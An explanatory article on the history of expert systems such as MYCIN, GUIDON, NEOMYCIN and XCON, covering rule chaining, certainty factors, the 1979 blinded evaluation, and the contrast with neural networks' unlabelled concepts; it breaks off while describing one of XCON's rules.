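# Expert systems, their human-readable concepts, and attempts to recover such concepts from neural networks

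## What an expert system is and why its concepts had names

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one field by applying stored expert rules and facts. Researchers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, and companies adopted it widely in the 1980s. In *Expert Systems and Common Sense* (1986), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy noted that almost all applied artificial intelligence at the time was based on expert systems. Tax-preparation software is an expert system that many people still use.

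Expert systems reason with concepts that people have named. A concept is a category or property that a system distinguishes and uses, whether or not it has a name, and a label is the human word attached to it. "Fever" in a medical rule is a concept with a label because a person typed it in. Neural networks, the programs behind present-day chatbots and image recognition, form their concepts during training, and these concepts don't come with labels. Some researchers have tried to build networks around named concepts, and others have tried to find and name the concepts inside trained networks. Both aim for reasoning that a person can follow and correct, which expert systems offered from the start.

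### Rules, facts and the program that applies them

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined an expert system as a program intended to embody an expert's knowledge and ability in a certain domain. MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of its builders' 1984 book on the project, required an expert system not only to produce expert-level solutions but also to be understandable to people and easily take in new knowledge.

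Such a program has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts. The inference engine is a general program that applies the rules to the case at hand, and it contains nothing about medicine or tax. A rule is an if-then statement that links one or more conditions to a conclusion or an action. MYCIN's builders point out that Babylonian scribes had catalogued thousands of such rules by about 650 BC, including medical ones with openings like "If, after a day's illness, he begins to suffer from headache". The inference engine adds automatic chaining to such rules, so that the conclusion of one serves as a condition of the next.

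Suppose a gardener writes four rules for a small adviser on houseplants:

- Rule 1: IF the soil is wet AND the leaves are yellow, THEN the roots are short of air.
- Rule 2: IF the roots are short of air AND the pot has no drainage hole, THEN repot the plant.
- Rule 3: IF there are fine webs under the leaves, THEN the plant has spider mites.
- Rule 4: IF the plant has spider mites, THEN keep it away from other plants.

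Forward chaining is reasoning from known facts to whatever follows from them. The user enters everything visible: wet soil, yellow leaves, no drainage hole and fine webs. The engine checks the rules and finds that the conditions of Rules 1 and 3 hold, so it adds to its store the facts that the roots are short of air and that the plant has spider mites. On the next pass, these facts satisfy Rules 2 and 4, and the engine adds the advice to repot the plant and isolate it. A third pass adds nothing new, so the engine stops.

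Backward chaining is reasoning from a question back to the facts that would settle it. This time the user has entered nothing and wants to know whether to repot. The engine looks for a rule that concludes "repot the plant" and finds Rule 2, which has two conditions. One is that the roots are short of air, which is the conclusion of Rule 1, so the engine checks Rule 1's conditions, wet soil and yellow leaves. No rule concludes either of those, so it asks the user about them. If the user confirms both, the engine only has to ask about the drainage hole, and if there is none, the answer is yes. It never asks about the webs. If the user had said the soil was dry, the engine would have stopped after that one question, since no other rule could establish that the roots are short of air.

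Forward and backward chaining use the same logic and give the same advice about repotting, but they differ in the work the system does and in its conversation with the user. Forward chaining suits cases where all the data arrive together and any consequence might matter. Backward chaining suits consultations where a person has to type every answer, which is why MYCIN mainly used it.

### What the names were for

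The hope behind expert systems was that if each symbol in the program stood for one thing a person could name, people could read the program's steps, question them, correct them one rule at a time, and reuse the knowledge elsewhere.

In the houseplant adviser, a gardener who has never programmed can read Rule 1 and disagree with it. A user who doubts the advice to repot can ask why, and the engine only has to print the rules it used: Rule 2 gave the advice, and Rule 1 supplied the claim about the roots. Researchers call this explanation faithful because it reports what actually produced the answer. If the plant is a pitcher plant, which grows in bogs and thrives in wet soil, the gardener can use the printout to trace the mistake to Rule 1, add the condition "AND the plant is not a bog plant", and leave the other three rules alone.

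MYCIN's builders held the same hope for real systems. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, describes the rules as separate pieces of knowledge, each meant to be used, understood or changed independently of the others. The builders also removed the medical knowledge and reused the engine to run knowledge bases in electronics and tax advising.

Each part of the hope may be harder to fulfil with a larger collection than with four rules. When the rules fit on half a page, anyone can see that editing Rule 1 also changes which plants the adviser recommends for repotting, because Rule 2 depends on Rule 1. Reading rules is also harder than it looks, and MYCIN's builders conceded that their rules made more sense in use than in isolation.

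The engine is easy to reuse in a new field, but McCarthy saw that the form of a rule ties its knowledge to the purpose it was written for. A person who knows that two objects often make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain a noise or explain a silence. A rule holds the fact only as part of one procedure. Rule 1 leads from wet soil and yellow leaves to airless roots, so it can't be used to work out what airless roots would look like, although the gardener who wrote it could answer at once.

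### Where the hope came from

McCarthy (1958) had set out the central idea decades earlier. *Programs with Common Sense* proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would reason with sentences in a formal language. Users would improve it just by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. McCarthy contrasted this with ordinary programming, where a person gives the machine a sequence of commands, and each command depends heavily on its place in the sequence and on the machine's state when it arrives. Statements of fact depend much less on either, so people can add them later, and the machine can work out their logical consequences for itself.

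In the same paper, McCarthy made an early complaint about neural networks, then called nerve nets. He thought a machine could discover an abstraction only if it could represent it in a fairly simple way. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already improve the weights it gave to different features of a position, but no scheme of the time could have discovered a general principle of play. A nerve net could in theory produce any behaviour, but a small, interesting change in behaviour that was easy to state in words had no simple counterpart in the net. McCarthy compared this to heredity by blueprint, where a random change to the drawings would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. He knew of no way to express abstractions except language, so he proposed that the Advice Taker reason in sentences.

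McCarthy's proposal was about form and left open how much a program would need to be told. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum began DENDRAL at Stanford in the mid-1960s. The program worked out the structure of unknown organic compounds from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks a sample into fragments. In the *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, Allen Newell (1984) classed DENDRAL as a forerunner of expert systems because it was built around a search through possible molecules, whereas one could view MYCIN purely as a body of knowledge.

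Feigenbaum concluded from this work that a program's power comes more from what it knows about its field than from the cleverness of its general method. In a 1987 paper, he and Douglas Lenat argued that much knowledge is the stored result of a search somebody has already done, and that remembering the result takes much less work than repeating the search. Everyone knows about electricity, for example, though few people have flown a kite in a thunderstorm. They also argued that general methods alone leave too many possibilities open, and that only a small part of specialised knowledge can be generalised to other fields without losing most of its power.

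To build an expert system, somebody has to get the knowledge out of the experts, field by field. Feigenbaum called this work knowledge engineering. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes it as the art of applying AI's tools to problems that need experts' knowledge. In practice it meant interviewing experts and writing what they knew as rules. Because the rules used named concepts, the experts could check them. A physician can check a rule about fever but not a table of unexplained numbers.

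Two broader theories of intelligence lay behind the engineering of expert systems. Newell and Herbert Simon presented one of them, the physical symbol system hypothesis, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any large enough symbol system can be organised to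 show general intelligence. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, as a short qualitative claim that guides what scientists look for, and stressed that it could prove false.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis does not require symbols to have labels that people can read. A symbol can be any pattern, and what it designates depends on how the system uses it. Newell and Simon did expect people to be able to read the symbols in practice, because people design programs and "we can open them up and look inside."

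The second theory does bring the reader in. Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, gave the name knowledge representation hypothesis to a view that, in Smith's account, most AI researchers had adopted. It sets two conditions on the structures inside any intelligent machine:

- Outside observers naturally take these structures to represent, as a set of statements, the knowledge that the machine shows.
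- The same structures play an essential part in causing the behaviour that shows the knowledge, and they do so whatever meaning observers read into them.

Smith gives the example of a machine that we are inclined to say knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded. According to the hypothesis, the machine contains an ingredient that we would read as "dinosaurs were warm-blooded", and this ingredient helps produce the machine's answers about where dinosaurs lived or why they died out.

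Something can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. A programmer's comment beside a line of code meets only the first, because the machine ignores it. A number deep inside a neural network may meet only the second, because it affects the answer but nobody can tell what it represents. Rule 1 of the houseplant adviser meets both. The adviser's explanations are faithful because people read the same rule that the program runs.

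However, the engine reacts only to the shape of the symbols. Smith observed that when an interpreter for the programming language LISP adds 2 and 3 and returns 5, the fact that the numeral 2 stands for the number two plays no part. Similarly, replacing "wet" with "G17" in every rule, question and answer would not change the houseplant adviser's reasoning. This is one source of later doubts about how much a label explains.

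Smith placed most expert systems of the time in this tradition but saw no reason to accept the strong version of the hypothesis, that knowing must involve such representations. Smith was also sceptical of the weaker version, that it is possible to build a machine that knows things in this way. Smith wrote this statement of the idea behind expert systems, the most careful one, in the years when the commercial boom was just starting.

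### First wave or second boom

Writers on AI often call expert systems the "first wave". The phrase follows a division made by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (Launchbury, 2017) distinguishes a first wave of handcrafted knowledge, where experts put what they know into rules, from a second wave of statistical learning, where a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data. In announcing a new research programme, DARPA (2018) said its own first-wave work began in the 1960s and its second-wave work in the 1990s. Many historians instead count booms in funding and enthusiasm, with the first in the 1950s and 1960s and the second in the 1980s, so expert systems that DARPA places in the first wave can also be described as part of the second boom.

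Launchbury illustrates the change with a desert race. In 2004 DARPA invited teams to build cars that would drive themselves about 150 miles through California and Nevada. None got further than eight miles. The vision systems could not reliably tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury credited the switch to machine learning and probabilistic methods. The teams also had another year to work on their cars, so the switch may not explain all of the improvement. But the example illustrates the limits of rules well, because nobody can define a shadow in terms a camera could supply, the way a tax lawyer can state the conditions for a deduction.

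Besides perception, expert systems had two other difficulties, even in fields where experts could put their knowledge into words. The first was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the limit set by how slowly people can put knowledge into a knowledge base. The second was brittleness, which is abrupt failure on cases just outside what the rules cover. McCarthy added that these programs usually fail to detect their own limits. For example, the houseplant adviser will recommend repotting a plastic plant if someone has been watering it, its leaves have faded to yellow and its pot has no drainage hole.

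### Neural networks and their unnamed parts

Programmers build a neural network by arranging many simple calculating units in layers and letting a training procedure set the numbers that connect them. Unlike with an expert system, nobody writes down the knowledge the network needs.

Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a unit might have two inputs, soil moisture at 0.9 and leaf yellowness at 0.7, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of 1.2 and 0.5, the sum is 1.08 + 0.35 = 1.43. The unit then subtracts a threshold, say 1, and outputs the remaining 0.43, or zero if the result is negative. This output is the unit's activation, a word also used for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input. If the soil were nearly dry, at 0.1, the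 same unit would compute 0.12 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.53 and output zero.

A neural network's weights start out random, so its first answers are useless. The training procedure compares each answer with the right one, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have brought the answer closer, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with other examples, 50,000 or 100,000 times in Launchbury's account and far more in the largest systems today. Defense Media Network describes a neural network trained on labelled photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits that can then recognise pets in new photographs.

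In that example, people supplied labels only for the answer. Training doesn't reward the units in between for matching human categories, only for passing on numbers that help the final layer get the animal right. The label "roots short of air" would not quite fit the unit that responds to wet soil and yellow leaves. Nobody put that concept there, and a healthy green plant in soaking soil also gives the unit a small activation, 0.2, that matches none of the gardener's rules. A unit's position has no meaning either, since swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves every answer the same. A concept that the network uses may also be spread over many units, so that no single unit can be labelled with it.

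The loss is clearest when someone asks for a reason. When a network classifies a picture as a cat, the only explanation available is that "cat" had the highest probability after all the calculations. Launchbury would have preferred an explanation that mentioned ears, paws and fur. Networks are also harder to correct, for the reason McCarthy gave in 1958. A change that takes one sentence to describe may have no simple counterpart in the weights. Launchbury also judged that networks had very little ability to reason. Later systems reason better than that, but their weights are no easier to read.

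Those later systems are mostly language models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program cuts the text into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every piece that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The input and output are text, but what the layers compute in between consists only of activations. If a user asks the model why it gave an answer, it generates a fluent explanation by the same process, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons it gives match the activations that led to the answer.

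## MYCIN: reasoning about infections in readable rules

MYCIN explained its advice with the same rules it used to produce it, so its explanations, unlike a language model's, were guaranteed to reflect its actual reasoning. A doctor could respond to any of its questions by typing WHY, and MYCIN would print in English the rule it was trying to apply. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects nearly a decade of experiments on MYCIN and related programs, including several that exposed the limits of readable rules.

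Edward Shortliffe designed the original version of MYCIN for bacterial infections of the blood. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, counted 200 rules. By 1978 it had almost 500, and most of the new ones dealt with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

### From a diagnosis back to a question

Doctors often have to start treating meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN's job was to work out from circumstantial evidence which organisms the drugs should cover. William Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduced part of a consultation about a patient called J. Smith. MYCIN had already established that the patient had bacterial meningitis and that the evidence about the organism was only circumstantial. Three rules, simplified here, led to its next question:

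- Rule 543: IF the patient has bacterial meningitis AND the evidence is only circumstantial AND the patient is taking corticosteroids, THEN the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.
- Rule 395: IF the patient is not immunosuppressed, THEN the patient has definitely not received corticosteroids (1.0).
- Rule 343: IF the patient is not a compromised host, THEN the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed (1.0).

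A compromised host is a patient whose defences against infection are weak for any reason. The numbers give the strength of each conclusion.

MYCIN chained backward from the goal of identifying the organism to Rule 543, where only the condition about corticosteroids remained open. Rule 395 could exclude corticosteroids if the patient was not immunosuppressed, and Rule 343 could exclude immunosuppression if the patient was not a compromised host. So MYCIN asked the doctor a broader question, question 23, about whether J. Smith was a compromised host. The doctor said no, so Rule 343 excluded immunosuppression, Rule 395 excluded corticosteroids, and Rule 543 failed without MYCIN needing to ask about corticosteroids.

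MYCIN searched more widely than the houseplant adviser. Most of its rules gave only partial support, so it tried every rule bearing on a goal instead of stopping at the first one that succeeded. It also broadened its goals. To check whether an infection was meningitis, it tried all the rules about the kind of infection, including those that pointed to other kinds.

### Asking WHY and HOW

Before answering question 23, the doctor typed WHY three times, and each time MYCIN's explanation moved one step closer to the original goal. MYCIN first printed Rule 343 and explained that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. It then printed Rule 395 and, after the third WHY, Rule 543, listing the conditions already established separately from the one still open.

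With HOW, the doctor could ask what a conclusion was based on. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces another consultation, in which the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that an organism could grow with or without oxygen. The program named Rule 027 and gave the strength of the conclusion. When the doctor asked how it knew the result of a staining test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

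MYCIN answered questions using a record of each goal, the rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why. The rules were stored in the programming language LISP and built from about 60 standard parts. Each part had a template for turning it into English, so the program could translate a new rule without anybody writing a separate explanation. After a consultation, doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not considered something. It processed free text crudely, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, but the vocabulary of infectious disease was specific enough to make this useful.

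The explanation program could read the rules but not the inference engine's code. Programmers had written how the engine worked into the routines that answered questions, so changing the engine without updating those routines could have made the explanations wrong.

MYCIN answered WHY in only one sense, by finding the rule that needed the requested information and reporting what that rule would conclude. It could not explain to a doctor why corticosteroids should point to *E. coli*.

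### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied MYCIN's rules expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan represented this uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to +1 attached to both rules and facts. A factor of +1 means a statement is definitely true, −1 means it is definitely false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances.

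Shortliffe gives the example of a rule with three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (a result of the staining test), rod-shaped and grows in oxygen. If all three hold, the rule concludes with a factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose that MYCIN holds the three conditions with factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The calculation then runs as follows:

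1. The conditions together take the lowest value, 0.6.
2. The engine multiplies this by the rule's own factor: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
3. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with, say, 0.5, the engine combines the two supports *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74.

The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty. The order of the two rules makes no difference, and partial evidence can never take the total past 1. MYCIN also ignored a rule if the combined value of its conditions was 0.2 or less, so that it wouldn't ask the doctor about very weak leads.

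MYCIN at first gave too much weight to evidence against a conclusion. It totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second from the first. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold. Around 1977 the team changed the formula for conflicting evidence, and the same case then scored about 0.99.

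Certainty factors were ambiguous. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the method in the 1984 book, most factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. A rule for burn patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A low factor could also mean that the rule's author doubted the rule. When MYCIN printed "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", the reader could not tell how much of the 0.8 came from the likelihood of the infection rather than its danger.

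The certainty factors also did not behave like probabilities. Shortliffe stated that the factors for mutually exclusive answers could not add up to more than 1. Yet in a sample answer that Scott and colleagues reproduced, MYCIN listed eight candidates for the identity of one organism, led by *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7.

Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of the scheme was ordinary probability theory with a hidden assumption that pieces of evidence are statistically independent, both among all patients and among those with the disease. This limits the strengths that experts can consistently assign, but an expert writing one rule at a time has no way to notice the limit. For example, if one patient in 11 has a disease and one finding supports it with a strength of 0.7, a second independent finding can have a strength of no more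 than about 0.04, because anything higher would push the probability of the disease above 1.

Adams also showed that certainty factors could rank diagnoses wrongly. Suppose a piece of evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more likely, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75, because the factor measures the rise in probability as a fraction of the largest rise possible. Adams thought MYCIN avoided serious problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, and he doubted that the method would work as well in many other fields.

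MYCIN's builders largely accepted the criticism. Shortliffe had made several of the same points in an internal memo in January 1976 and proposed an alternative that used the prior probability of each hypothesis. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. The builders conceded that there would be reason to doubt their existing method if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis instead of a group of leading ones.

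In emails from February 1976, the team worried about whether the certainty factors kept the rules independent. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, used factors as small as 0.05, which were meant to add up to something significant. Clancey objected that nobody could judge such a small weight without the whole context, and that changing it to improve the program's behaviour would undermine the idea of a rule as a separate piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins, another member of the team, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without hurting the system's performance.

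In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact values of the certainty factors in MYCIN's rules mattered. They rounded them to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases but the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three, probably because one drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's good advice is therefore weak evidence for certainty factors as a method, since much cruder numbers would usually have led to the same drugs.

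*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later confirmed that the method had problems, showing that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formulas MYCIN used to combine certainty factors. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later recommended belief networks instead. These represent facts as points joined by arrows and record how the probability of each fact depends on the facts that point to it.

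### The blinded evaluation of 1979

In two earlier studies, experts had approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice on blood infections. The builders didn't know whether this was good, because nobody had measured how often experts would approve of each other's advice. The experts also knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they judged it more strictly than they would a human consultant.

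*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one viral, one fungal, one tuberculous and one bacterial case. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. Together with MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, this gave ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

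| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
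| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's own doctors had prescribed two or three antimicrobial drugs in eight of the cases, though one or none would have been enough in six of them. In the three cases where MYCIN did not get approval from a majority of the evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, four evaluators chose penicillin alone themselves and four added a second drug.

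Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the study's main limitation was its small sample of ten cases. The differences among the ten prescribers as a group were statistically significant, but the student's low score may account for much of that, and MYCIN finished only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The result is stronger evidence that MYCIN matched specialists on this task than that it beat them. It gives no evidence about the value of readable rules, because the evaluators saw only the prescriptions.

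MYCIN nevertheless never entered routine use. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, lists nine steps from designing an expert system to releasing it. The 1979 study belongs to step four, a structured test of performance. Step five tests whether the intended users find the system acceptable, and essentially no expert system had formally gone through it. Yu and colleagues also left open how MYCIN would affect patient care, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. Using it took patience. In one consultation that Clancey reproduced, the doctor was still typing answers at question 39. Someone would also have had to keep the rules up to date, because some of MYCIN's recommendations were newer than those in any textbook. This unfinished work, rather than poor advice, seems to have kept the program at the prototype stage.

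### Teaching students with the rules

If MYCIN's rules contained expert knowledge in a form people could read, medical students should have been able to learn from them. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, a program that tried to teach from about 450 of these rules. The student acted as a consulting physician, asking for information about a patient and proposing diagnoses, while GUIDON compared the student's reasoning with MYCIN's. GUIDON's teaching rules were separate from the medical ones, so Clancey could connect the program to a knowledge base about structural engineering in about an hour.

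Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, described a session that changed his view of the rules. A student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's meningitis might be caused by the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although one of MYCIN's rules listed *Neisseria* as a possible cause in patients between 15 and 55. GUIDON rejected the answer because some of the rule's other conditions were still unknown, and nothing in the rule marked age as the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*.

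Another MYCIN rule suggested the bacterium *Diplococcus* if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. It had the same form as the age condition in the earlier rule, which was medical evidence, and was just as easy to read. People could tell the two apart because they already knew something about disease and alcohol.

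MYCIN also lacked the reasons behind its rules. One rule barred it from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight (under seven in some of Clancey's accounts). The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour them, but the knowledge base did not include this fact. Without that reason, nobody can judge when to break the rule. If an infection may kill a child and tetracycline is the only drug available, a doctor may prescribe it despite the risk of discoloured teeth.

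The experts may not have known these reasons themselves. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not. Some explanations that helped students were also false. For example, teachers had long told students that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, but biological research had discredited this account.

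The knowledge base also left out basic facts about the concepts in its rules, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A doctor reading the printout would know this from the name, but the program could use only the connections that someone had written down.

Clancey found that the order of the conditions in a rule contained an unstated strategy. MYCIN checked the conditions one after another, so rearranging them would have left each rule just as true but changed the consultation. The full version of Rule 543 put meningitis first, then the type of infection, then corticosteroids. Many other rules had the same pattern, so MYCIN considered infection first, then meningitis, then bacterial meningitis, and finally particular organisms. The program had no record of why its authors had chosen this order, so it could not explain the choice.

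MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them and had no medical meaning. In one consultation, it asked about alcoholism and, four questions later, whether surgeons had removed the patient's spleen, although both questions concerned the same bacterium. If a student had asked why one question came before another, the faithful answer would often have been that the earlier question's rule had a lower number.

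### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for which goals and hypotheses to consider and when. Structure is the categories and relations used to find relevant rules when following that plan. Support is the reason a rule is correct.

For Rule 543, the strategy is to look for factors that widen the range of possible causes. The structure includes the facts that taking corticosteroids is one way to become a compromised host and that *E. coli* belongs to a group of bacteria called gram-negative rods. The support is that corticosteroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

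Support matters most when a case does not fit the rules. Several years earlier, patients in the San Francisco Bay Area had developed meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* without visiting the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. Unusual winds had carried the fungus to them. Clancey pointed out that a human expert could fit this into what they knew about how infections spread, but MYCIN had only its rules.

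Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept medical knowledge separate from the procedure for making a diagnosis. They recorded a Stanford doctor, Tim Beckett, teaching students. Much of his advice was not about any particular disease. For example, he advised students to ask general questions early and to consider serious causes as well as common ones. NEOMYCIN expressed such advice as metarules, which are rules about how to use other knowledge. MYCIN had a few metarules, but they were tied to particular diseases. One made MYCIN consider a certain family of bacteria first if the patient had a pelvic abscess, but it did not include the general principle of trying common causes first.

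One of NEOMYCIN's metarules was "If there are unusual causes, then pursue them." If the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up its unusual causes, such as the gram-negative rods, and considered each in turn. A low white blood cell count was relevant to these causes, but NEOMYCIN first asked more broadly whether the patient was a compromised host. Unlike MYCIN, it could explain its questions in terms of the diagnostic procedure, for example by reporting that it was testing a hypothesis.

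For the redesign, Clancey's team spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules, working out what each condition was for. They also tried replacing the program that applied the metarules with rules in a logic language, but this made the system about ten times slower and the procedure too obscure to read or maintain, so they went back to the original program. Some of the strategy was still implicit in the order of the metarules. The project largely left out support, the explanations of why the rules hold. Clancey called such explanations a "bottomless pit", since each answer could lead to another question, eventually down to chemistry.

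In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still thought that the distinction between strategy, structure and support held up, but he had changed his mind about support, the justification for a rule. He had first seen it as an objective record of why the rule was correct. He now saw it as a design rationale, an account that people give of why they changed a model and what was wrong with the previous one. People can give many such accounts for or against the same rule, depending on how they use it. The chemistry of tetracycline is still a matter of fact, but a student learning the rule and a doctor deciding whether to break it need different reasons, so no single justification would serve everyone.

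In the 1970s Clancey had labelled his printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought a more accurate title would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He had also noticed that the meaning of a concept could drift while its label stayed the same. MYCIN's concept of a "significant" organism, for example, had grown to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. In 1983 he had hoped that better design would prevent this drift, but he now thought it was an inherent part of changing any such model. He wrote that if he could have started again, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

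## XCON: configuring computers with thousands of rules

MYCIN stayed a prototype, but XCON went into regular use at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, in January 1980. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, which he called R1 and Digital called XCON. It turned customers' orders into plans for assembling computers. Digital's products kept changing, so its staff had to revise the rules for as long as they used the program.

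### Completing an order

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of parts, and most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives, circuit boards and cables. Before assembly, somebody had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing and draw diagrams showing where each one went. Digital had tried several times to automate the job with conventional programs and failed.

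In *R1*, McDermott (1980) reproduced the program's output for an order from December 1979. The order contained ten disk drives of one type but only one controller for them, which could support eight. R1 placed eight drives, listed the other two as left over and noted that the customer might have forgotten a second controller. It also added five other parts that the order lacked.

R1 had a database of 420 components with about eight properties each, such as voltage and size. Its 772 rules contained the constraints on combining components, although only 480 dealt directly with configuring computers. The rest did general work such as counting parts and printing the results.

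Forward chaining suited the task because the whole order was available at the start. R1 also needed very little search, because at almost every step it had enough information to choose an acceptable next step, and it could make decisions in an order where each one affected only later ones. For example, whether a circuit board can go in a particular slot depends partly on the length of cable leading to it, so R1 assigned the boxes to cabinets before it put any boards in the boxes. Human configurers, especially novices, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to undo them.

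The exception was fitting boards into a limited number of slots while keeping them close to the best sequence. Nobody knows a general way to solve such packing problems without search. R1 tried the best sequence first, then looser ones, and if none worked, it added another box to the order. The first attempt worked in 18 of 20 sample orders, and the other two took three attempts each.

Avoiding search mattered because there were so many possible paths. In a shorter paper, also called *R1* (1980), McDermott estimated that about three rules could follow any given rule, and an average order took about 800 steps, not counting printing the results.

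### One rule and what fires next

Peripheral devices on a VAX shared a set of wires called a unibus, which a unibus adaptor connected to the rest of the computer. The adaptor needed a power supply with a particular regulator, the H7101. One of the rules in McDermott's report, ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-6, dealt with orders that lacked the regulator. In plain English:

- IF the current subtask is assigning a power supply
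- AND there is a unibus adaptor in a cabinet, at a known position
- AND the cabinet has room for a power supply for that position
- AND a power supply is available
- AND no H7101 regulator is available,
- THEN add an H7101 regulator to the order.

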